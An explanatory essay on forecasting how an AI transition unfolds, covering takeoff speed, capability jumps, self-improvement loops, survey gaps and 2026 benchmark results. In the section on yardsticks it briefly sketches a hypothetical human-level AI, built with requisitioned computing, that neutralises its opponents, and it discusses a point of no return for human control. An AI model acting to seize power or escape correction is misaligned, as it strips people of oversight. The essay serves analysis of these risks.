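# Forecasting how an AI transition unfolds, as distinct from when it comes

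## What a forecast of structure says that a date does not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. There are many estimates of when such a system will arrive, from surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models. A smaller literature deals with the AI transition, the course of the change around that arrival. It covers questions that a date for AGI doesn't answer: whether abilities improve suddenly or gradually, whether AI systems speed up the research that produces them, how fast firms and governments adopt the technology, and which of these things comes first.

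Ajeya Cotra, who earlier built one of the most influential models of AGI dates, uses a thought experiment in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) to show how much a date leaves open. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, measured at the average pace of the past twenty years or so, those fields will make in each calendar year afterwards.

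Cotra describes three views of how AI could speed up research and technology. On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a loop of self-improvement in software, and within months the result is far beyond human ability. Physical technology hardly changes during those months. Then inventions that would have taken human scientists centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology, arrive within months, weeks or days. On what the field calls the slow view, the loop also happens, but it requires machines to automate the physical side of making AI as well, so the speed-up takes years and people outside the AI companies see signs of it before 2028. Sceptics expect AI to make research only modestly faster, or merely to keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

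Suppose the sceptic's world makes 1.2 years of progress per calendar year, the slow world 10 and the fast world 400 (these rates are invented). In the two and a half years from the shared date to the end of 2030, they would make 3, 25 and 1,000 years of progress. A forecaster could predict the mid-2028 date exactly and still not know which of these worlds to expect.

### Words for the parts of a transition

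The field's vocabulary is loose, and several of its words do double duty. These senses keep timing and structure apart:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A defined event or level of capability whose arrival someone can check | An AI system completes nine in ten of a fixed set of week-long programming jobs |
| Timing forecast | A probability distribution over the calendar date at which a stated milestone arrives | "50 per cent by 2032, 80 per cent by 2045" |
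| Structural forecast | A claim about the order, spacing, speed and causes of the changes, without calendar dates | "AI will automate AI research at least two years before it automates half of office work" |
| Yardstick | The quantity in which someone measures progress | World output, or a benchmark index |
| Takeoff | The stretch between a lower and a much higher level of AI capability or impact | From AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs to AI that can do all of them |
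| Discontinuity | A single step on a yardstick worth many years of progress at the earlier rate | An index that rose 10 points a year gains 80 with one new model |
| Feedback loop | A chain of causes by which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI | A coding model shortens the work on its successor |
| Diffusion | The spread of an available capability into products, workplaces and institutions | Hospitals adopt a diagnostic system years after it first worked in a trial |

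People confuse takeoff and discontinuity more often than any other pair. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of a jump in years of past progress, so the index in the table made an eight-year jump. A takeoff can be short without any such jump. In a review of a 2023 takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the blog Astral Codex Ten compares the model's curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) treats the sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive aftermath as separate hypotheses, each of which needs its own argument.

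Each cycle of a feedback loop takes time, which is one reason to doubt the most abrupt scenarios. Even in the software loop, which has the shortest lags, training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Loops that run through chip factories probably have the longest lags.

Two people can picture the same future and disagree about whether it contains a jump, because the answer depends on what they measure as well as how they define their terms. In Cotra's fast future, physical technology barely changes and then advances very quickly. She notes that a chart of the AI systems' own cognitive ability over the same years would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029.

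### From Good to Christiano

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

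That argument contains no date. Good gave one separately, saying he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that scores old predictions, lists this one as closed and incorrect, but the missed date doesn't refute his argument about the loop. This is both a strength and a weakness of structural claims, because missed dates don't refute a claim such as "if anyone builds this, an explosion follows", and nobody can test it until the machine is built.

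By 2012 writers on the subject had begun to separate the two claims openly. Muehlhauser's chapter (2012) first discusses the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, then separately discusses the claim that, if human-level AI came, vastly superhuman AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to know how long the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives the equation behind this:

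rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence rises linearly. If the system does the work instead, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance makes the growth exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with that effort, growth is linear again. Much of the later dispute about self-improving AI is about which of these cases holds, and none of them includes a date.

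In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shifted attention to the years before superintelligence. He asked whether AGI would come as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration spread much more widely, and argued for the acceleration. He reasoned that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anybody builds the full one, and that a slightly worse version of AGI would already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year.

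"Slow" means something different here than it did for Bostrom. A world economy that doubles in four years and then in one is far outside historical experience, and the interval between the two doublings would probably count as "moderate" in his terms. Christiano even held that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner, a phrasing that Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, called disingenuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

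### What forecasters disagree about now

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts the present disagreement into three questions, about capability, diffusion and takeoff. The review, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, synthesises other people's arguments and contains no new measurements. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. It is still the most useful recent overview of the dispute.

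The capability question is whether today's deep-learning methods, given more computing power and data, are enough for AGI. The answer mostly affects the date. People who think scaling is sufficient expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, while those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. The answer can also affect how the transition unfolds, because a new method that worked much better than deep learning might produce a sudden jump in capability. That possibility is a large part of the case for sudden takeoff that Astral Codex Ten attributes to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

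The diffusion question is how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy once they exist. Sarma and colleagues at RAND cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap may partly reflect an expectation of slow diffusion, but Sarma and colleagues also list it among the effects of question wording, and a survey cannot separate the two. They expect the diffusion question to be the hardest to settle step by step, because fast uptake of chatbots combined with small effects in economic statistics is consistent with both fast and slow diffusion.

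The takeoff question is how fast AI improves after it reaches human level on the main cognitive tasks. Gradualists expect years of visible, continuous acceleration. Others think automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory where few outsiders could observe it. A third group expects superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI can automate research and development, because of bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory.

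The share of AI research that AI systems carry out would be direct evidence, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this share might have to rise just to maintain the present pace as problems get harder. Cotra's sceptics have the same possibility in mind. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research without any takeoff following.

Takeoff and diffusion can also happen at different speeds. If laboratories made rapid progress but adoption outside them was slow, the public would have little information about that progress until companies decided to deploy. Rapid adoption of gradual improvements could transform the economy without one dramatic advance in capability.

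### Sharing a date, sharing a shape

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He expects AI systems that are good at coding and research to produce the next generation of systems, in a self-reinforcing loop. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can accept so early a date and still dispute what follows. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, they allow that it "isn't crazy" to say that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, is already AGI. But they think the arrival of AGI will change nothing straight away and may never transform the economy.

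Part of that agreement on dates comes from how forecasters use the word "AGI". Cotra points out that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by it, which lengthens the takeoff they report. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2032, and expect identical systems in every year until then. If the first calls the 2026 systems AGI and the second reserves the term for the 2030 systems, the first will report a six-year takeoff and the second a two-year takeoff. Cotra avoids this problem in her own thought experiment by specifying what the AI can do instead of calling it AGI.

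People can also agree on the shape of the transition but differ on its date. In Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, human-level AI arrives around 2043. AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025, places its decisive events some fifteen years earlier, but in both forecasts AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up as a result. Sarma and colleagues regard even *AI 2027* as compatible with gradual takeoff.

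Davidson's model offers a hint that the shape of an AI transition might be a steadier part of the forecast than its date. When the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten changed the model's settings, most changes moved the date forward or back but left the acceleration in place. The same may not be true of the world, since according to RAND no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model independently.

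### What each kind of forecast is good for

The first reason to study the structure of an AI transition is that it affects how much warning governments get. In Cotra's slow scenario, they see factories and laboratories change before AI can do all of a scientist's work. In her fast scenario, they get months of warning and can see little change outside the AI companies. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer, because massive economic and social change would already be under way when the most dangerous systems appeared.

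The order of events matters too. If AI becomes dangerous in cybersecurity or biology before it is general, safeguards introduced only when AGI arrives will come too late. Labour policy, by contrast, can wait until effects on jobs have been measured.

The importance of a lead also depends on how fast technology advances. At the invented rates used earlier, a six-month lead equals about seven months of technological progress in the sceptic's world, five years in the slow one and two centuries in the fast one. Such a lead would hardly matter in the sceptic's world, but Cotra thinks that in the fast one it would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else.

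Some evidence suggests that officials respond to such differences. In war games that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Advice given in a war game is weaker evidence than a record of real decisions, but a date alone would not have given participants either the definition or the lead time.

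Plans with a fixed term or a deadline still need a forecast of the date. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, and needs some view of whether AGI will have come by then. A ministry budgeting for a data centre and a legislature choosing when a law takes effect need a timing forecast too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples from AI safety work. Backing candidates for junior political office is more useful if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, when they may hold more influential posts. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready today are most useful if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a summary of the same research note, which Forethought calls rough, advises weighting the probability of each date by the good a given strategy would do if AGI came then. That calculation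 requires a timing forecast.

Timing and structure are also correlated, so a forecaster who revises one has reason to revisit the other. The direction of the correlation is disputed. Cotra expects slower takeoffs to go with later first milestones, while *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early.

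## Stating the forecast without a calendar date

To state a structural forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure and defines a start state and an end state on it. The forecaster can then predict the order of events, the time between the two states, or the rate of progress after the start state is reached.

The automation of AI research is one example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale, from AL0, at which AI has no part in the work, to AL5, at which it works with full autonomy. A forecaster could say that the transition starts when an outside auditor finds 90 per cent of a company's research work at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or higher, and ends when 90 per cent is at AL5. An order claim would be that some company reaches the end state before AI can do half of all office work. An interval claim would be that the transition has an 80 per cent chance of taking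 between two and six years. A rate claim would be that a named benchmark index rises twice as fast in the first year after the start as in the year before.

None of these mentions a calendar year, but the start state may already have been reached. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic already estimates that more than 90 per cent of its work is at AL3 or above. If an auditor agreed, "two to six years" would become a range of dates for that company. The forecaster should also say beforehand whether the order claim counts as false or void if no company ever reaches the end state and AI never does half of office work.

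People agree more readily about order than about speed. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers agreed on one sequence: AI tools speed up programming, then AI systems handle parts of a research project under human direction, then they run complete research cycles alone. The researchers differed widely on when this would happen and how quickly. Their agreement on the sequence is less impressive than it looks because the sequence nearly follows from the definitions, since a system that can run a whole research cycle can presumably run part of one. A claim about order is more informative when either event could easily have come first.

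### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff can be applied to any series of growth figures. A series meets it if world output doubles over some four-year span that has ended by the time the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost every path would pass, because output also doubles over any four-year span that contains a one-year doubling, unless it shrinks in the other years.

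Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100 and both doubling within a year for the first time in year 8:

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output | Sudden path: growth | Sudden path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 8% | 117 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 13% | 132 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 20% | 158 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 35% | 214 | 3% | 119 |
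| 7 | 60% | 342 | 3% | 123 |
| 8 | 100% | 684 | 100% | 246 |

The gradual path passes because output rises from 117 at the end of year 3 to 342 at the end of year 7, a factor of 2.9. (By the end of year 6 it has grown by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling.) The sudden path fails because four years of growth at 3 per cent add only 13 per cent. Both results would be the same whether year 1 were 2027 or 2060.

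A path can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff without any discontinuity. Suppose growth stays at 3 per cent for four years and then runs at 5, 15, 45 and 100 per cent. Output grows only 1.8-fold over years 4 to 7, so it hasn't doubled over four years before it doubles in year 8 alone. Christiano's definition therefore classes this as a fast takeoff, although growth passed through intermediate rates. The test is also unclear for a world that settles at 20 per cent growth a year, where output doubles every four years but never in a single year. Anyone using the test has to decide in advance whether to count that as a slow takeoff or as no takeoff.

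### Davidson's gap and Cotra's rate

Christiano's test measures effects on the economy, whereas Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker, measures what AI could do if people used it. Davidson counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

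A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's work therefore includes cognitive tasks. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task. A single system that needs a whole data centre to run would satisfy "perform" but not "automate".

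Davidson calls the 20 per cent starting point "fairly arbitrary", but he chose it over 5 per cent because one isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, could take AI that far, and over 50 per cent because the world might already have changed beyond recognition by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so he puts the value of automating a fifth of that labour at about $10 trillion a year.

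The fixed 2020 weights matter because a task usually gets cheaper when machines take it over, so its share of spending falls. With current weights, AI could keep taking over work while its measured share hardly moved. The drawback of fixed weights is that they become outdated as new kinds of work appear that nobody did in 2020. Davidson acknowledges this problem, and also that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure in practice.

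A forecast of the rate of progress can use Cotra's unit, years of progress per calendar year. Dividing the time something would take at the old pace by this rate gives the time it would take at the new one. If a working fusion industry were 30 years away at the old pace, it would take three years at a rate of 10 and 25 years at a rate of 1.2. The weakness of the unit is that it is hard to measure across a whole field. Battery engineers can chart energy stored per kilogram, but nobody has an agreed measure of a year's progress in materials science as a whole.

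The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress in the next few years would compress the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Because the question was limited to "the next few years", someone who was certain of the speed-up but expected it later would also give a low probability. The study's conditional version comes closer to forecasting how the transition unfolds. In scenarios where AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent, presumably from the superforecasters' 8.

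### Whether output is the right yardstick

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that world output is overrated as a measure of takeoff. He cares more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. Anyone who uses growth as a proxy for the point of no return has to show that the two happen together.

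Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect that they might not. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and get past incumbents. But a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. He also points to European colonisation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850.

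The argument also undermines Christiano's test. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which several years pass between the first demonstration of a technology and any visible effect on output. AI improves gradually in full view, many groups have it, and smaller failures give warning of larger ones. By the time the economy responds, much better technology is ready, and annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period near 30 per cent. That world fails the test, although nearly everyone in it would have called the change gradual. In his opposite case, a government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but the economy grows slowly enough to pass the test.

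These cases show that output and danger can diverge, but not that they probably will, and Kokotajlo himself calls the arguments inconclusive. He proposes instead to call a takeoff slow to the extent that there are warning failures, diverse AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, many competing projects and a world already behaving strangely before the point of no return. He concedes that this definition has no precise criteria for settling a forecast, so two honest observers could live through the same decade and disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

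That is the best reason to keep output as a measure. Statistical offices already publish it, people can read it without deciding whether a machine is really intelligent, and a one-year doubling would be hard to miss. It also covers what a finance ministry or a pension fund needs to know. Davidson considered a growth measure, the number of years growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 per cent a year, and called it easily measurable. He preferred tasks because bottlenecks could hold growth back while AI capabilities exploded. A forecaster worried about loss of control should also prefer tasks, and use output as a second measure for the economic consequences.

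Once the yardstick is settled, a forecaster must still choose how to measure time. Tobias Baumann distinguishes three kinds of time in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering. Physical time is ordinary clock time. Economic time measures growth. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so each doubling counts as 20 years of economic time, however long it takes. Political time measures change in the relative power of people, institutions and values, and its unit is the amount of change in an average year at present.

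The two paths in the table each last eight physical years. In economic time, the gradual path lasts about 55 years, because output goes through nearly 2.8 doublings, and the sudden one lasts about 26. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff would be fast in physical time and much slower in economic or political time. This is reassuring only for people and institutions that speed up along with the economy, and a legislature that needs two years to pass a law may not. Economic time also stops making sense when growth is zero or negative. Political time has no index, so for now it is useful for posing questions but not for measuring.

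### A structural claim hidden in two dates

Some pairs of dates imply a forecast of structure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Read literally, the 69-year gap is a forecast of how long it will take to get from the first to the second.

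That number changed in the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by Portfolio in the Hungarian business press, gives the new years as 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. In the 2022 survey, the years were 2059 and 2164, a gap of 105. At face value, AI researchers took about two years to nearly halve their estimate of a central interval in the transition.

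Respondents probably did not forecast an interval between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, because the two milestones are almost the same. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the interval should be close to zero.

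The later milestone is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. But Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a forecast of slow diffusion. Respondents may also have read deployment into the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or some human somewhere to keep working. Either expectation would push the date back by decades for reasons other than feasibility.

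The survey's design adds a further problem, which is that no participant estimated the interval. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants answered the question about machine intelligence and others the question about labour. The 69 years are the difference between the two groups' medians, and that difference depends on the probability chosen. At a 10 per cent chance, the years were 2027 for machine intelligence and 2037 for labour, only ten years apart.

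Question framing seems to affect forecasts in two ways. AI Impacts asks some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which it will have a given probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing within one definition makes a difference of 10 to 15 years, too little to explain a gap of 56 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks seems to have a bigger effect. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Grace and colleagues wrote of the 2023 results that, if both terms refer to the same event, the difference "would seem to be a framing effect". Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the new round are still unsure of the cause.

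One response is to treat the two questions as evidence about a single date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis of the 2023 data, pools them and recommends quoting a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Those years are also 55 apart, but the gap reflects uncertainty about when one event happens, not how long a transition lasts. To learn how long researchers expect a transition to last, a survey would have to ask each respondent how many years will pass between machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and machines actually doing half of today's paid work.

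### Where date-free claims go wrong

People interpret milestones more loosely as they come closer. A forecaster who wrote "once AI does 90 per cent of AI research, progress will triple within a year" may have pictured laboratories almost without people. A supporter could cite Anthropic's figure of more than 90 per cent to claim that the milestone has been reached, although that figure covers all work in which AI at least collaborates. If progress then fails to triple, one side will say the forecast was wrong and the other that its condition was never met. The forecaster can prevent this dispute by writing the level of autonomy into the milestone, or by fixing a list of tasks and naming a person or body to judge them.

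The length of a takeoff depends on its starting point, even when the forecast doesn't mention "AGI". Suppose the share of tasks that AI can readily automate goes from 5 per cent to 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100 in successive years. The same takeoff lasts five years if measured from 5 per cent, three from Davidson's 20 per cent and two from 40. The length also depends on which tasks are counted. Simulations with Davidson's model give a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 for tasks in AI software and hardware research, largely because AI may reach 20 per cent of the research tasks much sooner. Readers can tell whether two published forecasts disagree only after converting them to the same start, end and tasks.

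"Human-level AI" is an especially poor starting point for measuring the transition. Baumann expects machines to keep a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, as with programs that play superhuman chess but lack common sense. If so, a system that matches people at its worst task will be far ahead of them at most others, so "human-level" describes a point nearer the end of the transition. He proposes measuring from when autonomous AI systems contribute 10 per cent of the world economy to when they contribute 90 per cent, but admits that their contribution will be hard to separate from everyone else's.

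A forecast stated without a calendar date can also depend on one through its conditions. Davidson's simulated intervals are conditional on full automation by 2100, which excludes runs that had not finished by then. Among takeoffs that begin late, slow ones are more likely to be excluded than fast ones. The cut-off probably changes the median little, but it removes some of the long intervals that a sceptic would most want to see.

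Other terms are hard or impossible to check. The point of no return may be visible only in retrospect, if at all. "Could readily automate" describes what firms could do with a year's effort, which statistics on actual use don't measure. Researchers could test it on a small scale by drawing a random sample of tasks from a 2020 list of occupations, paying for a year of integration work and counting how many of the tasks were automated.

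## Judging whether capabilities will jump

Forecasters sometimes use "discontinuity" loosely, for patterns other than a jump in level. Suppose a benchmark index has risen by 10 points a year. If it begins to rise by 25 points a year without any single model jumping ahead, its slope has changed. Even if the index keeps rising by 10 points a year, the effect on hospitals could be sudden once a system scores high enough for them to rely on it without a doctor checking its work.

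Smooth progress on one measure can also produce a jump in level on another, as apparently happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for sixteen years, but could not compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, and the record advanced by about 350 years of progress at the old rate.

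Someone who tracked aircraft range as well as the record could have predicted this. Grace thinks the jump from the first intercontinental missiles, which cut the trip from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, was also predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do it was bound to break the record by a wide margin.

### Jumps in the history of technology

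AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by dividing the increase since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracting the years elapsed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The 200 extra units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

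AI Impacts counts a jump if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls it large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps that each delivered ten years or more of progress at once. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the nonstop transatlantic flight of 1919, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor YBCO.

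These events have no single cause. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics, needed a critical mass of material to work, and followed a sharp rise in spending. The flight and the missile had to reach a minimum range. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such guns had been feasible for some time but that nobody had wanted one. The best reason she found for the Great Eastern was that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

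The frequency of jumps in this collection is a poor guide to technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that they gathered about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a bounty and personal contacts, and also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large robust jump, and AI Impacts treats this figure as an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate look at 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which may still be too high according to the analysis.

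A forecaster can draw two different base rates from the AI Impacts data. The average trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, which suggests a 1 per cent chance in any decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the average trend's total progress. The 14 per cent figure is the better starting point for a structural forecast, which asks how AI gets from one level to another, however long that takes. That figure should be lowered, however, to account for how AI Impacts chose its cases.

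The probability of a jump should then go up again if AGI is a special case. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that it is and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The two AI trends in the collection had no jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people remember as a breakthrough in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

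In 15 of the collection's 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should also raise their estimate of the odds of faster progress afterwards.

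### GPT-6 Astra on different yardsticks

We can apply the method to a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead on 24 July with 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

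A forecaster needs the earlier rate of progress to judge how big the step was. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post on ddxgz's personal blog, gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43 per cent. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so scores rose by 29.7 percentage points in the 92 days to 24 July. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken 101 days. They took 41, which puts Astra about two months ahead of the trend.

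Percentage points are a questionable unit for a test scored from 0 to 100, because scores can't keep rising at a constant rate. An alternative is the odds of success, the share of the test passed divided by the share failed. The odds rose a hundredfold between April and July. At that pace they would have risen almost eightfold from July to 3 September, but they rose only fourfold, which put Astra about two weeks behind the trend. Both calculations rest on a baseline of two data points, so neither is very reliable, but together they show how much the conclusion depends on the scale.

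Astra scored about 2 points above the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 2 points represent about 52 days of progress, before subtracting the time since the last record. The 2-point gain is also within the index's margin of error. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

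Opus 5 shows the same mismatch between measures. It led ARC-AGI-3 in July, scoring about four times as high as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released two weeks earlier and scored 7.8 per cent. On Epoch's index it scored 161.6, slightly below Fable 5's 162.5. On a third index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. The notable change there was the lower price, which may do more than a higher score to push a system past a threshold of usefulness.

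Some of the change in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the test set-up. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. With a second harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol without any change to the model.

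Press reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, a Standard result. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this. Reasoning effort also affects scores. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at the "High" setting, at which Astra scored 54.8 per cent. Up to 8 points of the step may therefore reflect the setting, although the same label may mean different things at different companies.

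None of these results comes near the ten-year jump that AI Impacts requires. At 14 points a year, a single model would have to gain 140 points on Epoch's index to qualify. The whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points. The AI Impacts cut-off suits bridges and ships, but AI moves so fast that a model one year ahead of trend could ruin a government's plans without counting as a jump. A regulator that reviews its rules every six months should probably worry about any unexpected gain of 7 points, which is half a year's progress.

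### Changes in slope

The evidence for a change in the rate of progress is much better than the evidence for a big jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, after which the top score on its index rose by about 15 points a year, up from about 8.

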